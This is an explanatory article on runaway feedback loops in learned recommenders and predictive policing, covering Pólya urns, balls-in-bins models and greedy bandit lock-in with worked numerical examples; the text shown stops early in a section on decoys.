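# Runaway feedback in recommendation systems: how a learned recommender comes to offer only one option

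## How a recommender learns from its own recommendations

A recommender chooses which options to offer people, such as products, films, songs or news articles, and updates its choices based on how people respond. People can respond only to what they see, so a recommender partly produces the data it learns from. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. Sometimes the loop leads to runaway feedback, in which recommending one option more than the others produces data that lead the recommender to offer it even more often, until it offers almost nothing else, whether or not that option is the best. The same can happen in systems that allocate police patrols, loans or job interviews, and some of the theory comes from work on those systems.

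Take a small online shop with two products, A and B, that are equally good: one visitor in ten buys either of them on seeing it. The shop has a single recommendation slot and 1,000 visitors in each round. In the first round it happens to show A to 520 visitors and B to 480. After each round it ranks the two products by total sales and gives the slot to the one on top. With average sales throughout, the first three rounds go like this:

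| Round | A shown | B shown | A sold | B sold | A's total sales | B's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 480 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 152 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 252 | 48 |

A has sold 252 times in 2,520 showings and B 48 times in 480, which is 10% in both cases. But A now has 84% of all sales, so anyone reading the sales report would think A was a hit and B a flop. The whole difference in sales comes from the 40 extra showings in round one and how the shop responded to them.

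### The four steps of the loop

The recommender starts by estimating how much an item is worth to a user. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, an introduction to the field, write this estimate as a function f(u, i) of user u and item i. In the shop, f is the item's past sales, so it is the same for every visitor. Large platforms compute a separate score for each pair of user and item from data such as clicks, purchases and viewing time.

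Next, in the textbook version, the recommender offers each user the item with the highest f(u, i) (the greedy rule), or a list with the highest-scoring items at the top. It then records how users respond and retrains by adding the new records to the old ones and recomputing its estimates. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the biases in such data, describes the same loop in three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results to users.

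Retraining lets a recommender's past recommendations influence its later ones. If the shop had fixed its choice after round one and never looked at sales again, it would have favoured A, but A's lead would have had no further effect. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a review of proposed remedies, describe real recommenders as retraining continually on users' reactions to the systems' own predictions.

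### What the shop cannot find out

From round two onwards, the shop learns nothing about B. The shop's figure for B stays at 48 sales, even if the maker improves B overnight so that one visitor in five wants it. This is lock-in, a state that the system does not leave through its own learning, even if another option is better. Castells and Jannach write that such a system "can get stuck in its own assumptions" and miss value in choices nobody observed. New products have the same problem, even though they have never had a bad round. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) point out in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that recommenders built on sales or ratings cannot recommend a product with little history, even if customers would like it.

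Missing clicks can also bias a recommender. Chen and colleagues note that a user may not have clicked on an item because it did not interest them or because they never saw it, and a log of clicks does not distinguish the two. Many systems nevertheless train on such logs by treating a missing click as a sign of dislike, so apparent evidence of dislike builds up for items the recommender withholds.

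*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares two film recommenders in a toy example. One bases each recommendation on what it has learned so far, and wrongly infers that two users have the same taste. The other recommends at random and does not make this mistake, but random recommendations serve users poorly. The loop is hard to correct mostly because the data that would show an error come from recommendations that look bad at the time.

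Random variation in who receives a recommendation can be enough to correct a recommender's errors, though slowly. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a platform that recommends one item to two groups of users, one of which likes the item more than the other. The platform began with a model that could not tell users apart, and it added a user's response to its training data only if it had recommended the item to that user. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that liked the item more. Predictions for the other group stayed poor for a long time and improved only because noise in the measure of past behaviour occasionally pushed a member over the threshold for a recommendation.

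### Two ways of overrating one's own results

An option's exposure is the number of times the recommender has offered it. Its true value is the average result it would yield if the recommender offered and measured all options in the same way. Its recorded result is what the system logs and learns from. An inflated result is a recorded result that exceeds the true value because the recommender recommended the option.

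The shop overrates A by counting successes without dividing by exposure. If n is a product's exposure and q its true value, its expected sales are n × q. A ranking by sales therefore mixes up how good a product is with how often the shop has shown it. Every sale in the log is genuine, and the error lies in the adding up. Dividing total sales by n gives q back, and A and B come out level at 10%. (The division repairs the comparison but brings in no new showings of B.)

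Dividing sales by the number of visitors who saw each option does not fix the other fault, because recommending an option raises the sales that the system logs. Suppose the shop starts afresh, puts a "recommended for you" badge on A, and leaves visitors to find B through the search box. If the badge persuades two more visitors in every hundred to buy, the shop may find, after dividing correctly, that A sells to 12% of those who see it and B to 10%. The figure for A is q + b, where q is the rate at which A would sell without the badge and b is the badge's effect. More data of the same kind will make the shop more certain of this figure without removing b from it.

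In practice the two faults often occur together. Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of placing an item near the top of a list. More people see the item, which raises its count, and people who trust the system judge it more favourably than they otherwise would, which inflates the result itself. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), a model resists exposure bias if the distribution of exposure does not affect its rankings in the long run. The shop's ranking by sales fails this test. A model that passes can still rank the options wrongly, because other errors may remain.

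### Three outcomes under one phrase

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They write that such systems can send police back to the same neighbourhoods "regardless of the true crime rate". Versions of this phrase are common in this literature, and it can mean three largely unrelated things.

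A recommender that learns from its own recommendations can turn a small real lead into all of the exposure. Suppose a shop shows products A and B 500 times each in round one, and sells A to 11% of those who see it and B to 10%. A outsells B by 55 to 50, and if the shop then shows only the better seller, A gets every showing from then on. A is the better product, but its small lead doesn't justify all of the exposure. Ensign and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to one area, with a probability equal to that area's share of the incidents logged so far, and logs an incident only where he is present (mathematically, this is equivalent to drawing coloured balls from an urn). If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes to the second area almost every day.

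Chance can also determine the split between equal options. Sales vary around their average, so in the original shop, with 520 showings for A and 480 for B, B would outsell A in round one about one time in three and become the "hit". In the patrol model with equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. An area's share can end up anywhere between none and all, and further patrolling does not bring the split back to even.

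In the most serious case, a worse option wins. If B were slightly better than A and sold to 10.5% of those who saw it, its 480 showings would produce about 50 sales, still fewer than A's 52, and the shop would drop the better product for good. Fleder and Hosanagar analysed a model in which this can happen however long the process runs. Customers choose between two products, and without recommendations 55% of them would buy the first. The system recommends whichever has sold more, and a customer accepts the recommendation with probability 0.75. The first product's share of sales then settles at either 89% or 14%. Early luck decides which, and in the model the second product, though less popular without recommendations, wins about 48% of the time. With weaker recommendations and a stronger preference (an acceptance probability of 0.25, and 90% of customers preferring the first product), only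 one end state remains, in which the first product has about 93% of sales.

These are different findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. In the patrol model, when crime rates differ and the officer's own observations are the only data, the true rates determine which area ends up with more patrols, but not how large its share is. The phrase "regardless of the true crime rate" describes this fairly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the police end up in the safer area, which the theorem rules out.

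### When offering only one option is the right answer

A recommender's purpose determines whether a winner-takes-all result, in which one option receives all or nearly all recommendations, is a failure. If a shop wants as many sales as possible from one slot and its visitors all have the same taste, it should offer the 11% product every time. Showing anyone the 10% product costs it money, though it may learn something by doing so.

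Ensign and colleagues set a different goal, which is that an area with a given percentage of the crime should get the same percentage of the police. They reason that this deployment would stop all crime if there were exactly enough officers to do so. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the right shares would be roughly 48% and 52%, so a system that sends every patrol to one area fails badly even if that area has more crime. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) raise a similar complaint on behalf of sellers, artists and writers in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that pick. The usual aim is to collect the highest total reward, which they argue can itself lead to a winner-takes-all division of exposure. They propose giving each option exposure according to its merit.

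Differences in users' tastes are another reason to vary recommendations. If 60% of visitors prefer A and 40% prefer B, a shop that offers everyone A has found the more popular product but serves 40% of its visitors badly. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) report that the feedback loop makes users behave more alike, and that users who benefit less from the system also have their behaviour homogenised more.

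De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) observe in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that even perfectly accurate scores would leave exposure very unequal, because users look mostly at the top of a ranked list and a tiny difference in score can decide what appears there. But Castells and Jannach cite work showing that majority taste can be a useful guide to what a user will like, so concentration on popular items does not by itself prove that a recommender has gone wrong.

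### Other feedback loops in automated decisions

The loop in the shop is one of several kinds. Pagan and colleagues identify five, classified by the part of the system that a decision changes, and simulate each on a platform that decides whether to recommend a single item.

| Loop | What the decision changes | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | Users without a recommendation left, and one group shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
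| Individual | What users really like | Interests moved apart towards the two extremes |
| Feature | The system's measurements of users | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Predictions became accurate quickly for the keen group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result that the system records | Predicted interest settled about 0.2 too high in one group and 0.2 too low in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

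The shop's lack of data about B is an example of a machine learning (ML) model loop, in which the system records results only for what it chose to offer. The badge that sells two extra units per hundred viewers is part of an outcome loop. In the simulation of that loop, recommending an item raised the probability of a click by 20%, and not recommending it lowered the probability by 20%. The model started out unbiased, then learned from the altered clicks as if they reflected users' interests. A system can contain several of these loops, and they need not be harmful. In the feature loop, for example, new data gradually reduced an error that the system had at the start.

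## Learning from counts of past successes

The simplest learning recommender counts each option's past successes and offers the options in proportion to those counts. The patrol model of Ensign and colleagues works this way, with visits in place of recommendations and logged incidents in place of successes. The officer finds crime at the true rate wherever he goes, so the results are not inflated, and any error comes from counting incidents without dividing by how many visits each place received.

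### Equal options and the Pólya urn

The incident log works like an urn with one ball for every logged incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. Unlike a classical Pólya urn, which gains a ball at every draw, this urn gains one only when he finds a crime. If both areas have a crime rate of 10%, it behaves like a Pólya urn running at a tenth of the speed.

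If the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the next ball added will be red with probability 60%, so on average the share of red stays at 60% and does not drift back towards 50%. Individual draws move the share, but by less and less, because one new ball changes the share far less among a thousand balls than among ten. The share therefore settles at a value that depends on the starting counts and on luck.

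Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to get the distribution of that value. If the urn starts with r red balls and s black ones, the long-run share x of red follows the Beta(r, s) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(r−1) × (1−x)^(s−1). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the long-run share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

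When the starting counts are large, they determine most of the final split, however they came about, and chance matters much less. For two Oakland neighbourhoods in the paper's simulations, the historical records held 609 and 379 incidents. Suppose that crime is equally common in both. Beta(609, 379) has a mean of 61.6% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the first neighbourhood's share settles near 62%, although the right figure is 50%. An officer who chose between them by tossing a fair coin each morning would log new incidents in roughly equal numbers.

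Franchini (2025) notes in the review *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that a Pólya urn with one ball of each colour produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. So a person who has only the incident log cannot tell a feedback loop between two equal areas from a real and constant difference between them. A record of the officer's visits would let them tell, because dividing incidents by visits gives the crime rate in each area.

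### A lead of one percentage point

Now let a visit turn up a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If the urn holds equal numbers of both colours, the next logged incident comes from A with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%, slightly less than A's current share of 50%. In general, if A's share is x, the probability is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1−x)).

This is smaller than x for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to fall. Franchini calls such a formula the urn function. It gives the probability that the next ball has a certain colour, given that colour's current share. The share tends to rise where the function is above x and fall where it is below x, and it can settle only where the two are equal. In the Pólya urn they are equal everywhere, so any split can last. With rates of 10% and 11% they are equal only at 0 and 1, and a share near 1 moves away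 from 1. A's share must therefore go to 0, whatever the starting counts. Ensign and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Renlund's theorem. A gap of 20 percentage points between the rates would have the same end result as a gap of one.

Ensign and colleagues do not calculate how long this takes, but the average daily gains give the answer. If the counts for A and B are a and b, then on an average day A gains 0.10 × a/(a+b) and B gains 0.11 × b/(a+b), so in percentage terms A's count grows 10/11 as fast as B's. This makes a proportional to b^(10/11), and the ratio a/b proportional to b^(−1/11). To halve the ratio, b has to become 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as large. Sariev, Fortini and Petrone (2021) show more generally, in *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors*, that the inferior options' share of draws falls as the number of draws to the power −(1 − m/M), where M is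 the average number of balls added after drawing one of the best options and m is the average for the best of the rest. Here 1 − m/M is 1 − 0.10/0.11, or 1/11, which agrees with the calculation above.

If each area starts with 500 logged incidents and gets one visit a day between them, B would have twice as many incidents as A after about 14 million visits, or nearly 40,000 years, ignoring chance variation. If A, the safer area, starts with 609 incidents and B with 379, A keeps its lead for more than 3,000 years. A large website might collect 14 million records in a day, but it would then need 2,048 times as many for the ratio of A to B to halve again. The ratio falls much faster when the rates are further apart. With rates of 10% and 30%, it halves each time the data grow 2.8-fold.

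The 10%-against-11% example correctly describes the limit, but it is misleading as a forecast. Over any period that a police force could observe, the starting counts would matter far more than the true rates, so in the model a worse option can stay ahead for that whole period even though the better one eventually wins.

The same drift can be desirable in clinical trials, where doctors want the best dose to dominate. Sariev and colleagues suggest using urns of this kind, with each patient's response to a dose changing the chance that the next patient receives it.

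### Results from outside the loop

Police forces also log crimes that residents report, wherever the officer is. A shop's equivalent could be sales to visitors who found a product through the search box. Ensign and colleagues add residents' reports to the urn with weight w and the officer's own discoveries with weight 1 − w. They assume that both kinds of record follow the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. The average amounts added to the urn each day are then as follows, with example values for λ_A = 0.3, λ_B = 0.1 and w = 0.5.

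| | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | λ_A = 0.30 | w × λ_B = 0.05 |
| Officer visits B | w × λ_A = 0.15 | λ_B = 0.10 |

If x is A's share of the urn, an average day adds 0.30x + 0.15(1−x) to A's count and 0.35x + 0.25(1−x) to the total. The share stops moving when A's fraction of these additions equals x, which simplifies to x² + x − 1.5 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.823, so A ends up with 82% of the patrols although it has 75% of the crime.

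Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much outside reports help.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 1 | 75% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents one area from taking all the patrols, but only the full weight removes the error. Outside reports help much more when the two rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, the second area ends up with 53.6% of the patrols. Its correct share is 52.4%, and without reports it would get 100%. With equal rates, any positive weight eventually brings the split back to 50%, so an accidental early lead disappears. This can take a long time, because at a weight of 0.1 the excess over 50% halves only when the data grow about 45-fold.

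Ensign and colleagues write that feedback does much less harm when crime rates are similar. In these figures, that is true if the log includes reports from residents. If the log contains only the officer's discoveries, a difference of one point is enough to eventually send all patrols to one area. Without this distinction, the remark seems to contradict the paper's theorem.

The benefit of using reports also depends on the assumption that residents report crime at the true rate, regardless of patrols. Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt this, citing evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people report more where they see more police, their reports become part of the feedback loop.

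### The Oakland simulations

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures for Oakland. The past incident counts and estimated rates of drug use came from data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. They compared the busiest neighbourhood, which had 609 recorded incidents, with the second busiest, which had 379, and separately with a randomly chosen one, which had 7. The estimated number of drug incidents per day was 3.69 in the busiest neighbourhood, 2.82 in the second busiest and 2.36 in the random one. Patrols in proportion to crime would therefore give the busiest neighbourhood 56.7% of the visits in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. Ensign and colleagues ran each 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data.

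With discoveries alone, the urns in both comparisons moved towards sending every patrol to the busiest neighbourhood. With discoveries and reports weighted equally, they settled at shares that were still too high but much closer to the right ones (the formula from the previous section gives about 60% and 66%). In both comparisons, the neighbourhood that received the most patrols had the highest estimated rate, so the simulations are evidence that a better option can get far more than its lead warrants, but not that a worse option can get the largest share.

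The comparison with the random neighbourhood is not very informative, because a start of 609 to 7 already gives the busiest neighbourhood 99% of the visits on the first day. The comparison between the two busiest neighbourhoods is more informative because it starts at 62%, but the share rises quickly largely because balls disappear. This keeps the urn at around 350 balls, so each new ball changes the proportions more. If each visit adds balls at the daily rates above, the arithmetic used for the 10% and 11% areas gives an average share after 1,000 days of above 90% with disappearing balls and only about 70% without them. Ensign and colleagues nevertheless report similar results without disappearance. Discarding old data also makes complete lock-in possible. If the last ball of one colour disappears and the log contains only discoveries, the officer never returns to that area.

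PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police and other forces used, treats crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate of further incidents nearby. Ensign and colleagues retrained it every simulated day on the previous 180 days of data, and sent the officer to each area with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. In 300 one-year runs without their proposed correction, PredPol's allocation fluctuated wildly from run to run. It neither settled at the correct share nor moved steadily towards sending the officer to one area every time. The urn theorem therefore correctly predicts that PredPol fails to learn the true rates, but not how it fails. All of these results come from simulated crimes and patrols.

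### When the leader gets more than its share

Many recommenders favour the leading option by more than its share of past successes. A ranked list does this if users look mostly at the top. Mathematicians model this case as balls-in-bins with feedback, in which an option with n past successes gets the next success with probability proportional to f(n). The usual choice is f(n) = n^p. If two options have 60 and 40 successes, the leader's chance of getting the next success is 60% for p = 1, 69% for p = 2 and 98% for p = 10. As p grows, the model approaches the greedy rule.

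Whatever the starting counts, one option eventually receives every further success with probability one if and only if the infinite sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + … is finite. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, traces the argument to Rubin and extends the result to random f. Oliveira gives a short version of the proof in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*.

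We can analyze this model by giving each option its own clock, which rings at each success. An option with n successes waits a random time, on average 1/f(n), for its next one. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, A's clock rings next with exactly the probability that the model assigns to A. The sum of an option's average waits is the average time it needs to collect infinitely many successes. If the sum is finite, each option would collect infinitely many successes in a finite time on its own clock. The two times differ with probability one, so one option finishes first, when the other has only a finite number of successes. From some point on, every success therefore goes to the option that finishes first. If the sum is infinite, neither option finishes in a finite time, and both keep collecting successes forever.

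For f(n) = n^p, the sum of 1/f(n) is finite when p is above 1 and infinite when p is 1 or less. The Pólya urn has p = 1, which is the boundary between the two cases. In *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, Oliveira and Spencer describe a further threshold at p = 1/2, which determines whether the leader keeps changing. This threshold depends on whether the sum of 1/f(n)² is finite.

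| Power p | Long-run split between two equal options | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | One option gets everything | One option, permanently |
| Exactly 1 | Random | One option, permanently |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 50% each | One option, permanently |
| 1/2 or less | 50% each | The lead changes hands for ever |

For powers between 1/2 and 1, one option stays ahead for good, but its share of the total falls towards 50%. An option can therefore lead the sales chart for years without runaway feedback.

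When p is above 1, a few early successes can determine which option wins. If p = 2 and each option starts with one success, the probability that a given option gets every later success is 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × ..., or about 27%. Since this can happen with either option, one of them gets every success after the start in about 54% of histories.

Once the counts are large, a lead is very hard to reverse. Oliveira shows that if one option has 52% of a large number of successes, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51%. Oliveira and Spencer find that the chance that a trailing option takes the lead for good shrinks exponentially with the initial number of successes. But a clear leader can take a long time to appear. Oliveira proves that the chance that the eventual loser still holds 40% of n successes, for example, falls only in proportion to n^(1−p). For p = 2, ten times as much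 data cuts that chance to a tenth, but for p = 1.1, about 1,000 times as much data only halves it.

The clock argument also works when one option is better. Suppose the recommender offers A and B in proportion to the squares of their past successes, and A succeeds 10% of the time and B 11%. A's average waits are then 10% longer than B's, but both sums are still finite, so either option can finish first. If each starts with one success, A eventually gets all the recommendations about 45% of the time, and about 20% of the time even if B is twice as good. If offers are instead proportional to the successes themselves, the better option always wins eventually. A worse option can therefore win permanently without inflated results if the recommender offers the leader more often than its share of past successes.

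These models add one success at a time, but many recommenders retrain on batches of new data. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, studied batches of varying size. For p above 1, one option still takes all but a negligible share, as long as the batch sizes do not vary too irregularly. For p = 1, the outcome depends on how the recommender allocates each batch. If it allocates each success in the batch independently, as when a website makes a separate random choice for each visitor, both options keep a real share. Sidorova contrasts this with earlier results for batches that go entirely to one option, where one option takes over with certainty if the batches stay large relative to all the data so far, for example if each batch doubles the total.

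### Popularity-based recommenders that settle down

A 2016 theorem by Bressan, Leucci and colleagues seems to contradict much of this. *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties* proves that a broad class of popularity-based recommenders leads to the same long-run market split whatever people bought before the recommender started. In the model, users buy products one at a time and can buy the same product repeatedly. A user u follows a recommendation with probability α_u and her own taste otherwise. Each recommendation is a random item from the past purchases of a user she trusts, so products are recommended in proportion to their popularity.

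Let x_u be the long-run share of some product in u's purchases, and b_u the probability that she picks it when following her own taste. The shares must satisfy

x_u = (1 − α_u) × b_u + α_u × (the average share among the users she consults).

There is one such equation for each user, and because every α_u is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. If all users buy equally often, follow recommendations equally often and consult the whole market, the product's long-run market share equals the average taste, so the recommender does not change it.

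Every user sometimes ignores the recommendation, which prevents the runaway. Let x be a product's share of past purchases, α the probability that a user follows the recommendation, and b the probability that a user who ignores it buys the product. The urn function, which gives the probability that the next purchase is that product, is (1 − α)b + αx. This is a straight line with a slope below 1, so it equals x only at x = b. If α were 1, it would equal x everywhere, and the model would become a Pólya urn, in which the starting counts have a permanent effect.

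Independent taste guarantees that every product somebody likes keeps some sales, but the single limit also requires recommendations in proportion to past purchases. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, customers ignore the recommendation a quarter of the time, but the market still has two possible end states because the system always recommends the top seller. In an example from Franchini that falls between these extremes, each customer asks three randomly chosen earlier buyers which of two products they bought, then buys the majority's choice with probability p and the other product otherwise. Up to p = 5/6, the market settles at 50% each. At p = 0.9, it settles at about 85% to 15%, and which product gets the larger share depends on early purchases.

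Bressan and colleagues tested their model by simulating purchases on six real social networks, with every user following recommendations 20% of the time. In the long run the recommender changed a product's market share by at most 0.2%. They attribute the small effect to the structure of social networks, but they also drew users' tastes at random, so differences in influence would largely average out over tens of thousands of users. When they added an artificial user whom everyone consulted and who always recommended the same product, that product's share rose by between 5% and 50%, depending on the network. They also tried recommending products in proportion to the square of their market share, which their theorem does not cover. The results varied widely between networks and depended heavily on the starting shares.

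The theorem also concerns averages over many possible histories. In simulations where recommendations drew only on each user's last 100 purchases, the probabilities of recommending a product kept fluctuating. When users recommend from their whole purchase history, the speed of convergence depends on how often people follow recommendations. Bressan and colleagues show that the distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as t^(α−1), where t is the number of purchases and α is the highest probability of following a recommendation. Halving this bound takes about 2.4 times as many purchases at α = 0.2 and about 1,000 times as many at α = 0.9, so at the higher value an accidental early lead could outlast the products.

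## Always choosing the option that looks best

Suppose the shop ranks its products by sales per showing instead of total sales, and no result is inflated. It then has a correct average for each product and gives the slot to the one with the highest average so far. A worse product can still take the slot permanently.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, or bandit problem for short. A method is usually measured by its regret, the expected number of sales it loses compared with choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the best option's true value and T is the number of visitors, regret is μ* × T minus the expected number of sales. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to T, so the loss per visitor never goes away. With the best methods, regret grows roughly as log T, so the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

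### One unlucky trial

Suppose product A sells to 60% of the visitors who see it and B to 50%, and the shop shows each product once before it starts to follow the greedy rule. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A fails to sell and B sells. A's average is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low because it has one sale on record, so the shop never shows A again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give this as the classic example of how the greedy rule fails. The shop then loses an average of 0.1 sales per later visitor, so this case alone adds 0.2 × 0.1 × T to the regret over T visitors, or 20,000 sales per million visitors.

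The shop can also settle on B in two other ways. There is a 20% chance that neither product sells at first. If the shop then picks at random between the tied products, the first one to sell keeps the slot. This is B in 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 45% of cases, which adds another nine percentage points to B's chance. If both products sell at first, the shop takes longer to settle, but it sometimes settles on B. Altogether, the shop settles on the worse product more than a third of the time.

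The patrol officer's cruder method always ended up favouring the area with more crime, because he never completely stopped visiting either area. The greedy shop has better estimates, but it is less certain to end up favouring the better option because it can stop offering that option entirely.

### Why underrating lasts and overrating does not

After the unlucky start, the shop rates B at 100% instead of 50%, and A at 0% instead of 60%. It therefore shows B and not A, so B's average soon falls towards 50% while A's stays at 0%.

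In general, a worse option can win permanently only if the recommender underrates the better one. If the shop ends up showing only B, its average for B converges to B's true value of 50%. Its average for A, which no longer changes, can't be higher than that, or the shop would show A again. The estimate for A must therefore be at least ten points too low. Overrating the worse option loses some sales while the error lasts, but it can't cause lock-in by itself. This argument assumes undistorted results, because if B's results were inflated, its average would settle above its true value.

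We can also work out which product the shop ends up showing. Suppose each product's results are in a fixed list, and the shop reveals the next entry each time it shows the product. Apart from ties, the product whose running average has the higher minimum keeps the slot. If A's average would at some point fall below every value that B's average ever takes, the shop will drop A when it reaches that point, if it hasn't already. A lucky streak helps B only if it raises the minimum of B's average. If the two products are equally good, chance decides which has the higher minimum, and the shop eventually stops showing the other.

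### More trials before the choice

Testing each option ten times instead of once does not solve the problem. The chance that A fails all ten trials is only about 1 in 10,000, but the shop can drop A even if some of its trials succeed. There is a 17% chance that A's average after ten trials is 40% or less, and a 48% chance that B's average stays above 40% from its tenth trial onwards. If both happen, the shop drops A immediately and permanently. The two events are independent, so the probability of this outcome is at least 8%.

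Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, turn this argument into a general theorem. With N initial trials of each option and a difference Δ between their true values, the greedy rule never offers the better option again with a probability of at least about

(1/√N) × e^(−cNΔ²),

where c is a constant, as long as N is not tiny and the true values are not too close to 0 or 1. While N is small compared with 1/Δ², the exponential factor hardly matters, and a hundred times as many trials only cut the bound to a tenth. Once N is much larger than 1/Δ², the bound falls very quickly. For a difference of ten percentage points, 1/Δ² is 100 trials, and for one point it is 10,000. Small differences are therefore the hardest to protect, although each mistake also costs less.

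The risk also remains when customers start from sensible beliefs instead of trials. Suppose customers expect one product to satisfy 60% of buyers and another 50%, and these expectations are right on average across many such pairs of products. Each customer updates on all earlier results and buys whichever product now looks better. Banihashem and colleagues prove that there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries the second product. The expected difference between the products starts at 0.1, and new results can move it up or down but do not change its average. Customers try the second product only once the difference has fallen to zero or below. Since the difference cannot exceed 1, its average can be 0.1 only if it stays positive in at least a tenth of cases. In some of those cases, the untried product is better.

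### Optimistic and pessimistic choosers

This model describes customers of a review site who see all earlier results and choose for themselves. Customers who take averages at face value collectively follow the greedy rule. Banihashem and colleagues also let customers adjust an average up or down by as much as √(η/n), where n is the number of times people have tried the option and η measures how far customers stray from the average. An optimist adds the full margin and a pessimist subtracts it. If η = 1, and A has satisfied 3 of 10 buyers and B 500 of 1,000, an optimist scores A at about 0.62 and B at about 0.53 and chooses A, while a pessimist chooses B.

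| Customer | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | 50% | B |
| Optimist | 62% | 53% | A |
| Pessimist | 0% | 47% | B |

The margin is larger for an option with less data. Optimism therefore favours the neglected option, and pessimism counts against it.

If every customer is optimistic, the chance of permanent failure falls exponentially as η rises, but it does not reach zero for any fixed η. A's average may be so low that even its optimistic score is below B's, and A's margin stays the same while nobody tries it. To avoid linear regret, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of customers, as it does in UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm. More pessimism brings no such improvement. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same minimum chance of failure for pessimists of any degree as for neutral customers, provided there are enough initial trials. They also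 ran 1,000 simulations for each of several values of η, first with true values of 55% and 45%, then with 51% and 49%. Failures were most common among pessimists, less common among neutral customers, and least common among optimists.

A few optimists can protect everyone else, because all customers see the same results. The optimists keep trying A until its average is close to its true value, and by then even pessimists can see that A is better. If 5% of customers are optimists, the part of the regret bound that covers this learning period is 20 times as large as when everyone is an optimist. That part still does not grow with the number of customers, and the chance of permanent failure falls with η as it does when everyone is an optimist.

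A recommender can also start with optimistic scores. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule that adds imaginary results to the real ones. It scores an option with S successes in N trials as (S + α)/(N + β) and offers the option with the highest score. Suppose the shop sets α and β to 2, so each product starts with two imaginary sales in two imaginary showings. If A fails its first real trial, its score is 2/3 instead of zero. B's true value is 50%, so its score eventually falls below 2/3 and the shop offers A again. The shop can now drop A permanently only after A has had at least three more failures than successes.

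Zhou and colleagues split the regret into the part from trying worse options during the learning period and the part from settling on a worse option. Adding more imaginary successes increases the first part but exponentially reduces the second. They argue that a product launch or clinical trial ends after a limited number of choices, so accepting a small risk of settling on the wrong option can lead to less regret than continual testing. In their numerical experiments, always choosing the option that looked best, with well-chosen values of α and β, did at least as well as leading bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

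Customers who each make several choices might also explore for their own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) study customers who each make a fixed number of consecutive choices, incur a small penalty for each attempt and may stop early. Some try uncertain options early so that they can choose better later. But for any fixed number of choices per customer, there is a positive chance that everyone gives up on the better option, and average regret grows linearly. A customer with only a few choices left will not try an option even once if its past results are bad enough.

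### Decoys

So far, the shop has learned about A only by showing A. Many recommenders also use what they learn about one option to predict another. To find out when this keeps the greedy rule from failing, Slivkins and colleagues give the recommender a list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a true value to every option. The correct function, f*, is on the list, but the recommender does not know which one. After each result, it selects the function that best fits all the data so far, by least squares, and offers the option that function rates highest.

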